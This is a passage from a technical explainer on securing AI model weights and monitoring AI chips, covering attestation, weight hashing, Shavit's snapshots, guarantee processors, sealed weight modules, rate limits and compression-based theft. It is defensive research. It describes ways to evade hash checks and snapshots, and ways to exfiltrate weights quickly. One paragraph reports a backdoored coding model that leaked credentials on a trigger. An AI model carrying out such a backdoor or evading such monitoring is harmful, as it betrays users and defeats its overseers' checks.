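The HC1's weights are public, so we can't learn from it how well hardwiring would protect secret ones. Bajic says that Taalas chose Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was openly available. Anyone can download the weights from Meta, so nobody needs to recover them from the chip with an electron microscope. The first test of that protection will come when a developer hardwires a valuable model that it hasn't published.

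Such a developer could scramble the weights before fixing them in the wiring and send the chip the key each time it starts. Taalas hasn't proposed this, but Huang and colleagues have described a similar scheme for resistive arrays. Someone who photographed the chip would see only scrambled weights, and the developer could again withdraw the model by withholding the key.

### Selling the chip or selling access

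falkai compares a hardwired chip to an openly released model. Nobody oversees how people use it, there is no log, and the developer can't revoke access. The important difference, in falkai's view, is that people can't duplicate a chip the way they duplicate a file. Anyone who wants to misuse the model needs to have a chip.

This is a considerable advantage for a secret model. A file can reach millions of people within days, while the number of chips is limited to what the factory makes. A developer or government could count the chips and restrict their sale. falkai suggests that a country could buy a million chips with a model for its own language and public services. The country would no longer depend on a foreign supplier to keep them running, and it couldn't use them for a military model. But the seller would be unable to cut the buyer off the way a cloud company can.

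The limit is less reassuring if the chips are cheap. falkai describes someone buying a few thousand devices, removing their guardrails and using them to produce disinformation. At the HC1's speed, 2,000 chips would generate 34 million tokens a second. Anyone can already do this with an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B on rented GPUs, so hardwiring would mainly lower the cost.

These arguments apply to chips that users own. Taalas itself offered the HC1's model through a chatbot and an online service, and heise online says that it was aiming at data centres rather than phones or other small devices. As long as the maker keeps the chips, it can control access in the same way as any other online service:

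| | Openly released weights | Hardwired chip sold to a user | Hardwired chip behind the maker's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the exact weights | Download the file | Reverse-engineer the chip or steal the design files | Obtain a chip first, or steal the design files |
| Log of use | None | None, unless the device keeps one | The service can keep one |
| Stopping a user | Not possible | Get the chip back | Close the account |
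| Correcting a fault | Publish a new version, which users can ignore | Replace the chip, or supply an adapter that the user may be able to remove | Replace the chips, or add an adapter or filter |
| Fine-tuning | Any weight | Adapters only | Whatever the service allows |

The controls in the last column come from the software and staff around the chip. A server with ordinary GPUs could offer the same controls and would be easier to update. The advantage of hardwiring is that an intruder who takes over the server finds no file of base weights to copy.

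AMD's plans fall between the last two columns. AMD intends to use the technology alongside its GPUs in systems it sells to data centres, which the customer would operate. The customer could log requests and close accounts, but the developer would have to rely on the customer to do so and to return or destroy the chips when asked. Confidential computing and attestation could enforce some of these conditions on the GPUs. Neither Taalas nor AMD has said whether the hardwired chips will support them.

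## Logging which weights a chip holds: hashes, attestation and guarantee processors

Once an auditor has identified a chip as an HC1, they can tell from the chip type which base weights it holds. Most other chips load their weights from a file, so the auditor has to find out which file was loaded. Standard attestation reports cover the device, its firmware and the software it launched, but not the model, which is usually loaded later.

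### From the weight file to a signed report

The software that loads the weights can fill this gap by hashing them and adding the hash to the report. This takes five steps:

1. The developer hashes the approved weights and signs the hash.
2. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the software it launches, including the program that will load the weights.
3. That program copies the weights into protected memory, hashes the copy and sends it to the GPU.
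4. The program adds the hash to a measurement register, a small store in the hardware that software can add to but not overwrite.
5. The auditor sends a fresh random number. The hardware signs it together with the register and the hashes of the software, and the auditor compares these with the approved values.

In step 4, the hardware combines the new entry with everything already recorded:

*new value* = hash(*old value*, *hash of the weights*)

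A program that has recorded the wrong model can't get back to the earlier value without restarting the machine.

The chain can break at several points. Operators often round weights to fewer bits before using them, which changes the hash. A draft that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, therefore gives each rounded version its own signed record. The auditor then has to trust whoever signed that record.

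The order of operations in step 3 also matters, because if the program hashes the file on disk and then reads it again to load it, an operator who controls the disk can supply the approved file for hashing and a different one for loading. An altered program could also record the approved hash without reading any weights. Step 2 would expose the alteration, but only if someone has checked that the approved program works correctly.

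After loading, the register no longer reflects what happens in memory. If the program applies an adapter or loads a second model without recording it, or an attacker flips some bits, the machine can still produce a valid report with the approved hash. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a partial remedy that EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are working towards. In EQTY Lab's version, keys in the processor and GPU sign a record of the software first loaded and a temporary key, which then signs any data or code loaded afterwards. This log would include an adapter but not flipped bits.

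A machine can also hold the approved model but answer requests with a different one. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) use "service integrity" to describe whether customers get the model they contracted for. They reviewed 120 studies and found no cryptographic or hardware protection that customers could use against a dishonest provider without that provider's cooperation. So the operator who might substitute a cheaper model has to agree to install the log. GuardNN's signed hashes would expose the substitution, but ordinary attestation wouldn't.

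In August 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE announced TRACE, a common format for hardware-backed records of what software ran and which rules governed it (OPAQUE, 2026). A shared format would make records from different suppliers easier to compare, but each record would still depend on the software that produced it.

Despite these gaps, hashes can reveal changes that testing misses. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open model from Alibaba. When its input contained a trigger while it was working as a coding assistant, the model handed over project credentials. Testers who didn't know the trigger could easily miss this, but the altered file would have a different hash from the original. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking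 a model's signature before testing its behaviour. This check won't catch a backdoor that was already in the file when the developer signed it.

### Hashing everything or a sample

At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 140 GB. A machine that can read and hash 10 GB a second, roughly the speed of the encrypted link to a B200, needs 14 seconds to hash them all. This adds little to the start-up time, especially if the program hashes the weights while transferring them.

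Rehashing the weights later can detect changes made since loading. The machine should stop answering requests during the check, or a malicious program could restore each part of the original weights just before the check reached it. A 14-second pause takes up 0.4% of the machine's time if it happens every hour, and 23% if it happens every minute.

For more frequent checks, the auditor can sample the weights. The developer divides them into 140,000 blocks of 1 MB and signs a list of the blocks' hashes, which takes up about 4.5 MB. The auditor then picks *n* blocks at random. If a share *f* of the blocks has changed, the chance of picking at least one changed block is:

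*chance of detection* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Each pick has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on an unchanged block, and the change escapes only if every pick does. For the 140 GB model, this gives:

| What has changed | Share of blocks | Chance with 300 blocks (0.03 seconds) | Chance with 15,000 blocks (1.5 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One block in 100 | 1% | 95% | Almost 100% |
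| 28 blocks | 0.02% | 6% | 95% |
| One block | 0.0007% | 0.2% | 10% |

Sampling quickly finds a substituted model but usually misses a small edit. Help Net Security reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. In a 70-billion-weight model, that would be 14 million weights, which would fill only 28 blocks if they were adjacent. If the attacker scattered them at random, each block would contain about 100 of them, and checking almost any block would reveal the change.

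Repeated sampling helps detect a change that stays in place. Checking 300 blocks every hour adds up to 15,000 in about two days. An attacker who makes the change only briefly can still avoid detection.

The auditor also has to know that the hashes come from the weights in use. A dishonest operator could run a program that hashes an untouched copy of the model on disk instead. The operator therefore must not be able to replace the hashing program.

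### Shavit's snapshots

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes having the chip's firmware do this logging. This would let a government check that nobody had used large numbers of AI chips to train a model in breach of agreed rules.

At random moments, the firmware freezes the chip and copies the weights in its HBM to the operator's storage. It also hashes the weights. It then either keeps the hash in a part of the chip that only firmware can write to, or signs the hash, sends it to a trusted server and resumes the chip only after the server confirms receipt. The timing has to be random because the operator could otherwise swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

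Inspectors later visit a random sample of chips. They check the serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit includes these visits because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation, as TEE.fail later showed for server processors. For each hash, the operator has to provide the record of a training run that would have produced the hashed weights, including the run's data and settings. The inspectors then have to verify that the record is genuine, which remains an unsolved technical problem.

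In Shavit's example, an operator has 100,000 chips, and each takes a snapshot every ten days on average, which gives it a 95% chance of taking at least one in 30 days. Inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days.

A footnote describes inference as a particularly straightforward case. The firmware, the random snapshots and the sampling of chips also work for a deployed model, and the inspector no longer has to verify the training record, which is the hardest part. The weights don't change during inference, so the inspector can compare each hash with a list of approved ones, and the operator doesn't have to store a copy of every snapshot.

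Suppose 100 of a data centre's 10,000 chips run an undeclared model for 30 days. About 95 of them will have recorded it, so *f* is 0.95%. By the same formula as before, inspectors who examined about 240 chips would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that did.

Large training runs take weeks, but a dishonest operator can replace a deployed model with an undeclared one for as little as an hour. If each chip takes one snapshot every ten days, the chance that a given chip takes one during that hour is only 0.4%. More frequent snapshots would help but would interrupt the service more often.

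The inspector also needs hashes of the weights as each chip stores them. Serving software divides a model among several chips and may rearrange its weights, so one chip's memory won't have the same hash as the original file. The developer would have to calculate approved hashes for every arrangement in use. The firmware must also distinguish the weights from the key-value cache and other data in memory. Shavit suggests that the operator declare where the weights are, and that inspectors later check the declaration against the code that ran on the chip.

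The method can show what the monitored chips held, but it can't show that the model ran nowhere else. Shavit acknowledges that someone could copy the weights undetected and run them on consumer GPUs, which the proposal doesn't cover. Many AI chips sold before Shavit's proposal also lacked the necessary security features.

### A guarantee processor beside the accelerator

In a study for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Petrie and Aarne propose a separate device for these checks. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, combine a guarantee processor with a protective enclosure. The processor monitors an AI accelerator and checks that it follows agreed rules, and the enclosure protects both from tampering. They want the processor to have an open design so that companies and countries that don't trust each other can examine it.

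An enclosure that reveals tampering is enough for inspectors to verify past use, but guaranteeing how the chip will be used also requires the enclosure to respond to tampering. For example, a conductive mesh in its walls can detect a cut and trigger capacitors that send a destructive voltage through the accelerator. Such an enclosure is hard to build because a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the cooling system has to remove it without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools.

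How much the guarantee processor can see depends on its position:

| Position | What it can observe | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator chip | Memory and the chip's internal state | Needs the manufacturer's help |
| In the HBM | The weights and other stored data | Current HBM has little or no programmable logic |
| In the network card | Traffic between servers, and possibly HBM contents | Doesn't see traffic that stays inside the server |
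| In the server's management module | Power use, and possibly HBM contents | Easier to deceive, because it isn't on the main data path |

HBM with built-in processors, like Samsung's HBM-PIM, could make the second option practical. For now, Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, because other companies can replace it without redesigning the accelerator.

If the weights arrive over the network, the network card can hash them as they pass through. A fast modern card handles 100 GB a second, so 140 GB of weights takes 1.4 seconds. The card can also hash an encrypted file without decrypting it, provided the developer has published the hash of the encrypted version too.

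After that, the weights stay in HBM and no longer pass through the card. To check them again, the card has to read the GPU's memory over PCIe. An attacker may be able to forge the replies, because they pass through several other components on the way. NVIDIA's confidential computing also blocks outside devices from reading this memory, so an operator would have to give up a protection against theft to allow the check, unless NVIDIA changed the design. Petrie and Aarne think NVIDIA may have to change it anyway, to make confidential computing efficient across several servers.

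The guarantee processor could record hashes of memory snapshots, as in Shavit's proposal, and the programs the accelerator runs. It could keep these logs private unless an incident required an investigation. In the most ambitious version, the developer would declare every operation, and the guarantee processor would repeat a random selection to check that the results match.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs about 10 programs a second and that describing each takes 1 KB, so the log would grow by 10 KB a second. This estimate seems far too low for a language model. The 9-billion-weight model in Asad and Grunseid's tests needed about 41,000 submissions a second, which would add 41 MB a second to the log at 1 KB each. However, the log should compress well because the sequence of submissions is similar from one token to the next.

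The guarantee processor can block unauthorised work by acting as an interlock, through which all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes. It could block weights whose hash isn't on an approved list. It could also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved accelerators could read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's links to other GPUs would take the equivalent of 3% of its computing power, and that encrypting all HBM traffic would take 11%. Dedicated circuits could reduce this overhead.

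The guarantee processor could also require a licence that expires after, say, three months, and stop the accelerator if the operator doesn't renew it. Each licence could specify the oldest version of the rules that the device may use, which would force operators to install updates. Operators could deliver licences by any means, so even a data centre without an internet connection could use the system. Shorter licences would let a regulator or developer act sooner but would mean more work for the operator. The device could require several parties to sign each update, so that no single government or company could impose rules alone.

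The only existing prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution. Power measurements can help identify what type of work a chip is doing, but they can't show which weights it holds. The proposed research programme would cost between $10 million and $100 million, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts were easy to integrate. They say state-backed attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though at an unknown cost per device.

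### Releasing the key only to approved machines

Developers can already restrict where a model runs without new hardware if a key service releases the decryption key only to a machine with an acceptable attestation report. According to Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, the key service in ordinary data-centre software relies on the server-management system to identify the program requesting a key. With attestation, the hardware provides that evidence instead. For models on customers' own equipment, Lahiri's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) likewise recommends verifying the system and software before releasing the model.

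In 2026, OPAQUE published an open specification for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. Imran Siddique, the company's chief platform officer, explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest is a file identifying the weights and listing the approved serving software and the hardware evidence a machine must provide. The model's developer and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it.

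When a machine requests the weights' key, the key service sends it a single-use random number. The serving software creates a temporary public and private key. The hardware signs a report that covers the random number, the software's hash and the public key. If the policy requires a GPU, the machine provides evidence for the GPU too. The key service checks all of this against the manifest and then encrypts the weights' key so that only the temporary private key can unlock it. Someone who forwards another machine's report therefore gets a key they can't decrypt.

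The machine must renew its permission at set intervals. If it doesn't, its software has to stop serving the model and erase the key. This resembles the flexHEG licence, but it is enforced by the serving software rather than a separate processor. Whoever deploys the system has to connect the renewal check to the serving software and a reliable clock. They also have to make sure the software erases the decrypted weights, because erasing the key doesn't remove them from GPU memory.

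The specification is at an early stage. The public demonstration uses made-up attestation evidence and loads no model. It releases a placeholder key for approved software and refuses it for a modified version. The reference software passes all 91 of OPAQUE's own tests, but these don't check the cryptographic evidence from GPUs. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds.

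The key service can't tell a genuine report from one signed with a stolen hardware key, like those extracted in TEE.fail. A thief could use a single forged report to obtain the decryption key and decrypt the weights, and refusing later renewals would not get them back. The approved serving software is another risk. The Agentic AI Foundation article points out that if this software has a function for exporting the weights, it still has that function after passing attestation. The developer therefore has to review the code as well as record its hash.

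### Which chips allow these checks

A machine can hash weights at loading only if they come as a digital file that passes through a trusted program or device. It can hash them again later only if it can read back every bit exactly. Withholding a key works only if the weights stay encrypted or scrambled until the machine receives the key, and withholding is most useful when the machine needs the key every time it starts.

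| Where the weights are | Hash at loading | Hash again later | Withhold the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| External DRAM | Yes | Yes | At every start |
| HBM | Yes | Yes, but confidential mode blocks outside devices | At every start |
| Near-memory chips | Yes | Over the slow outside connection, or in the memory if the auditor trusts it | At every start, if the design encrypts the weights |
| On-chip SRAM | Yes | Only if the chip can read out or hash its own weights | At every start, unless the chip makes its own key |
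| Resistive arrays | Only when someone programs the array | Only if the cells can be read exactly | Only if the stored weights are scrambled |
| Fixed wiring | Only for adapters | Not needed for the base weights | Only for adapters, or if the wired weights are scrambled |

The manufacturer of an SRAM chip could build a hashing circuit beside the memory and let only the hash leave the chip. The chip then wouldn't need a port for reading out the weights, which a thief could also use. At 10 GB a second, the circuit would hash the 230 MB on a Groq chip in 23 milliseconds, and all 576 chips holding a large model could do this at the same time.

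## Keeping weights inside a sealed device: the secure weight module

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all the computation on them inside, and offer only a narrow interface enforced by hardware. The interface would accept questions and return answers, but it would have no command for reading a weight. This design goes further than a chip that releases only a hash of its weights.

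The agenda was published in July 2026 and draws on the views of more than 20 people from industry, government and research. They ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and the module eighth, and did not put the module among the ten most cost-effective priorities. Irregular, which co-wrote the agenda, acknowledges that it could profit from several of the recommendations, mainly those on testing and auditing.

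### From encryption keys to weights

Banks keep their most important encryption keys in hardware security modules (HSMs). An HSM signs or decrypts data on request but never releases the key. In a 2024 report, RAND recommended developing similar devices with an interface for machine learning, because it thought off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote that report and also worked on the 2026 agenda.

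SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that similar measures could take five years to deploy. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to 4 years for developing tamper resistance against state attackers, and they think the complete module is probably several years from production. They name no prototype or funder in their agenda.

The module is much harder to build than an HSM because it needs what amounts to a full GPU, while an HSM contains fairly simple circuits. Decades of research have also shown that an HSM can answer requests without revealing its key. No comparable theory exists for language models, and every answer reveals a little about the model.

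In the proposed design, one part of the memory holds the weights and can be written only once. A separate part holds inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and fixed pathways between the two parts prevent weight data from entering it. The accelerator supports only the operations that inference needs, so an attacker has no general-purpose instructions to misuse. An independent monitor checks that the chip carries out only valid operations. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the module erases its contents.

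It isn't clear how permanent "write-once" is meant to be. If the developer can erase the memory and load it again, a faulty model is easy to replace. If not, replacing the model requires a new module, much as it requires a new chip with the HC1.

The closest existing standard is FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices, published by NIST. Gekker and colleagues consider it a foundation, but it wasn't written with state attackers explicitly in mind, so they want a stricter specification that also covers advanced physical, electromagnetic and power attacks. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) examines threats to whole data centres and gives basic recommendations.

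### Compared with confidential inference

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes a design that relies on TEEs, which developers can already rent or buy. The weights are encrypted in ordinary storage. A program in a TEE obtains the key through attestation, as in OPAQUE's scheme, and decrypts them.

The hardware determines where the weights are decrypted. If the accelerator can obtain the key itself, the main processor only passes on encrypted data. Otherwise, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, as with NVIDIA's bounce buffer. The paper also allows for accelerators without their own TEE. The weights then cross the connection unencrypted, and the paper warns that this setup is not fully secure.

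| | Confidential inference | Secure weight module |
|---|---|---|
| Place of decryption | TEE on the accelerator, and often one on the main processor too | Inside the sealed device |
| Trusted hardware | Processor, accelerator and their makers' signing keys | The module, its enclosure and its signing key |
| Trusted software | The program in the TEE and everything packaged with it | The module's firmware |
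| Within reach of a compromised operating system | Encrypted weights, and all traffic to and from the TEE | Encrypted weights before loading, and traffic through the interface |

The confidential inference design assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the operating system. This attacker can't read the weights directly, but can copy the encrypted file and keep it in case the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher. The attacker can also send malformed data into the TEE to try to trigger a bug in the software that reads it. That software may include a Linux kernel and large libraries such as PyTorch. If the developer retires a flawed version of the program but forgets to revoke its access to the key, the attacker can start the old version and exploit the flaw.

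The key service may be an easier target than the TEE. Many developers would run it in their own cloud account, where someone who takes over an administrator's login can change who may decrypt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a stricter option that puts the key service inside the TEE. They read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this, though they acknowledge it is difficult to engineer.

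Gekker and colleagues argue that even the most advanced TEE systems depend on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights. The module would replace them with one device, which they hope will be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that its main protections work. This simplicity is the best argument for building it, but the module would still need firmware updates and would have to prove that it is genuine before a developer sends it any weights. An attacker who obtained its signing key, as the TEE.fail researchers did with Intel's, could pose as a module and receive the weights.

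Neither design stops a compromised operating system from using the model. It can submit its own questions and keep the answers. It can also read users' questions unless the users encrypt them all the way to the TEE or module.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

If the weights can leave a machine only through one interface, a limit on that interface sets a minimum time for stealing them:

*minimum time* = *size of the weights* ÷ *permitted rate*

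If the module can send out only 1 MB per second, copying 1 TB of weights takes about 11.6 days. As long as separate hardware enforces the limit, it still slows a thief who has found a way past the module's internal separation.

Experts consulted by RAND disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap for honest users, while others thought them both ineffective and harmful. Part of the answer depends on what the model produces. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how much data a typical user would receive per day. If users spread their requests evenly over the day, a limit of 1 MB a second would allow:

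| What each user receives per day | Data per user | Users within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 KB | 2.9 million |
| Text and one image | 1.5 MB | 56,000 |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 30 MB | 2,800 |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 75 |

The limit is more than enough for text but far too low for video. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that turn its output into sound or pictures. Only the language model's own output then has to cross the boundary.

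The limit must also apply to the combined output of all copies of the model. If 100 modules hold the same weights and each may send 1 MB a second, a thief who has compromised them all can copy a different hundredth of the weights from each and have the full set in under three hours.

A rate limit slows theft, but the delay helps only if monitoring is good enough to catch the theft before it finishes. If the chance of detection is 10% per day, a theft that takes 11.6 days has about a 70% chance of being caught. At the 0.1% per day that Brown and colleagues assume, the chance is only about 1%.

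### Compression shortens the theft

In January 2026, Brown and colleagues reported that a thief could compress a model's weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss before sending them, which could cut the time needed for a theft from months to days. A thief can compress the weights more than an ordinary user would because the compressed copy doesn't have to run efficiently and can take much more work to restore.

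Their direct evidence comes from small models. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After restoration, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, down from 56.5%. At 0.58 bits per weight, it scored 48.4%. The 7-billion-weight version's score dropped further, from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits and 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, although the researchers used much less data to restore it.

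The evidence for factors near 100 is weaker. Measurements of numerical error suggested that Llama 3 70B might shrink by a factor of 160, but Brown and colleagues did not test whether the restored model would work. It seems safer to plan for a factor of about 16 and treat 100 as possible.

For the 1 TB model, a factor of 16 reduces the minimum time from 11.6 days to 17 hours, and a factor of 100 reduces it to 2.8 hours. If the chance of detection is 10% per day, the thief has about a 7% chance of being detected in 17 hours. To restore the original delay, the developer would have to lower the limit to 62.5 KB or 10 KB a second. Even 10 KB a second would serve about 29,000 of the text users in the table, so a strict limit is still practical for a text service.

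Brown and colleagues examine several defences:

- Upload limits set to the minimum that real users need. The researchers call these one of the most straightforward and effective measures.
- Training the model so that its weights are harder to compress. This made compression only 3 to 10% more costly.
- Changing the weights at intervals in ways that leave the model's answers the same, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found that an attacker could cheaply undo this for one layer, but recovering a whole model seemed much harder.
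- Hiding a watermark in the weights that records where and when a server held that copy. It took 0.1 seconds to compute and survived further training, but nobody tried to remove it on purpose.

They favour the watermark because it adds little overhead and is fairly robust. It can help identify the source of a leak but can't get the weights back, so it complements a rate limit but can't replace one.

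A thief can also train an imitation of the model on its answers, and a rate limit does little to prevent this. At about 4 bytes per token, a limit of 1 MB per second still allows more than 20 billion tokens a day. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the module could return only the most likely tokens instead of full probabilities, withhold the model's written reasoning, add noise, and watch for suspicious patterns of questions. They still consider imitation an open problem for many uses.

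### What researchers and auditors lose

The narrow interface also shuts out people with good reasons to look inside, such as engineers trying to find where a model's calculation went wrong. Gekker and colleagues suggest signed error reports and limited measurements that reveal nothing about the weights. However, such reports can cover only the kinds of fault the designers expected.

Interpretability researchers need a model's intermediate results to study how it reaches its answers. Suppose a model has 80 layers and each produces 8,192 16-bit numbers per token. The results for one token would take up 1.3 MB, so a limit of 1 MB a second would release less than one token's results each second. Releasing these results is also dangerous because a thief could calculate the weights from them, as with near-memory chips.

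The module can't fine-tune a model, because its accelerator is built only for inference and its write-once memory can't store the new weights. It could load a small signed adapter into its working memory, but somebody would first have to train that adapter on another machine that held the full weights.

The module could give outside auditors a signed hash of its weights and let them test the model's behaviour, but they couldn't search the weights for a hidden backdoor.

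Researchers could run approved queries inside the device. A researcher would submit an analysis, the module would run it on the weights, and only a short result would come out. If each result were 1 KB, it would take a billion of them to copy out a 1 TB model uncompressed. But running arbitrary analyses requires the general-purpose instructions that the design removes. A fixed set of analyses would avoid this, but researchers often don't know in advance what they need to measure, and someone would have to check every addition to the set for ways to leak weights.

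Another option is to keep a separate research copy in an isolated room with very few authorised users. This preserves full access, and auditors could compare hashes to confirm that the copy matches the sealed one, but the research copy becomes the best target for attackers. RAND warns that a less secure extra copy can defeat an otherwise comprehensive system. Some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND also argues that most uses don't need free access to all the weights, so better interfaces could ease the conflict between security and access. This argument is more convincing for serving customers than for interpretability research.

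The confidential inference design does not cover fine-tuning or interpretability research. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that even the developer might lose access to the weights and could destroy the unencrypted original once the encrypted version is ready. That would leave no copy for research. RAND's highest security level also rules out backup methods for recovering keys, so a false alarm that erased the last key would permanently destroy the model.

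### Fitting a large model into an enclosure

Brown and colleagues use a model of 1.8 trillion weights as their example of a large system. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 3.6 TB, and at 4 bits they take up 900 GB. The 4-bit version would need at least:

| Storage | Capacity per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Groq's SRAM | 230 MB | 3,914 |
| Taalas's planned HC2 | 20 billion weights | 90 |
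| Cerebras's wafer | 44 GB | 21 |
| HBM on a B200 | About 180 GB | 5 |

These figures leave no room in SRAM or HBM for the key-value cache and other working data, so a real system would need more memory. Still, an ordinary server with eight B200s could hold the model. At up to 1,200 watts each, the eight GPUs would give off as much as 9.6 kilowatts of heat, which a cooling system would have to carry out through the wall of a tamper-resistant enclosure. The 16-bit version would need at least 20 GPUs and 24 kilowatts of cooling.

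The agenda describes the weight store as on-chip memory, which rules out a large model on a single chip for now. HBM inside the enclosure seems more practical. SRAM's protection against bus probing matters much less here, because the enclosure protects the memory bus too.

Fast erasure becomes more important. Cutting the power would mostly erase SRAM and HBM, but the module would have to overwrite every cell of a resistive array. Overwriting 1.8 trillion 4-bit weights would take about 12 minutes at a rate of 1,024 one-bit cells every 100 nanoseconds. Overwriting many arrays in parallel would be faster, but they would all need emergency power during an attack. Fixed wiring meets the write-once requirement, but the module would have to destroy the chips to erase the weights.

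A model too large for one enclosure has to be split across several linked modules. An output token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits, while a vector of 8,192 16-bit numbers passed between modules takes 131,072 bits, about 7,700 times as much. A data-rate limit tight enough for the final output would therefore block the traffic between modules. The modules could exempt these links from the limit and encrypt them, but each would first have to verify that the device at the other end was genuine. An attacker who got a fake module accepted could extract data quickly over the exempt link.

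### RAND's secure data centres and the place of hardware

Operators could also seal the whole building that houses a large model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities divided into strictly separated parts, with one-way links called data diodes and formally verified rules for communication between the parts. RAND says that proven technologies are enough to build such a facility today, whereas the module still needs years of development. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

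RAND gives hardware a more modest role in ordinary deployments. Its *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends hardware-based encryption of stored weights, along with access controls and storage on secure servers. A fuller list from RAND adds isolating the storage from outside access.

RAND's 2024 report adds stronger hardware measures as the expected attacker becomes more capable. It defines five security levels, from SL1 for amateurs to SL5 for the highest-priority operations of the most capable states:

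| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures for access to the weights | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software interfaces that make copying harder | 2 |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing and output limits enforced by hardware | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated storage, with HSM-like devices still to be developed for models in public use | 8 |

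Each level includes the measures of those below it. RAND generally advises organisations to get one level working well before paying for the next, but to start early on measures that take years to develop. A developer that still lets hundreds of employees copy the original weight file would gain little from a sealed module, because a thief could take the file from one of them.
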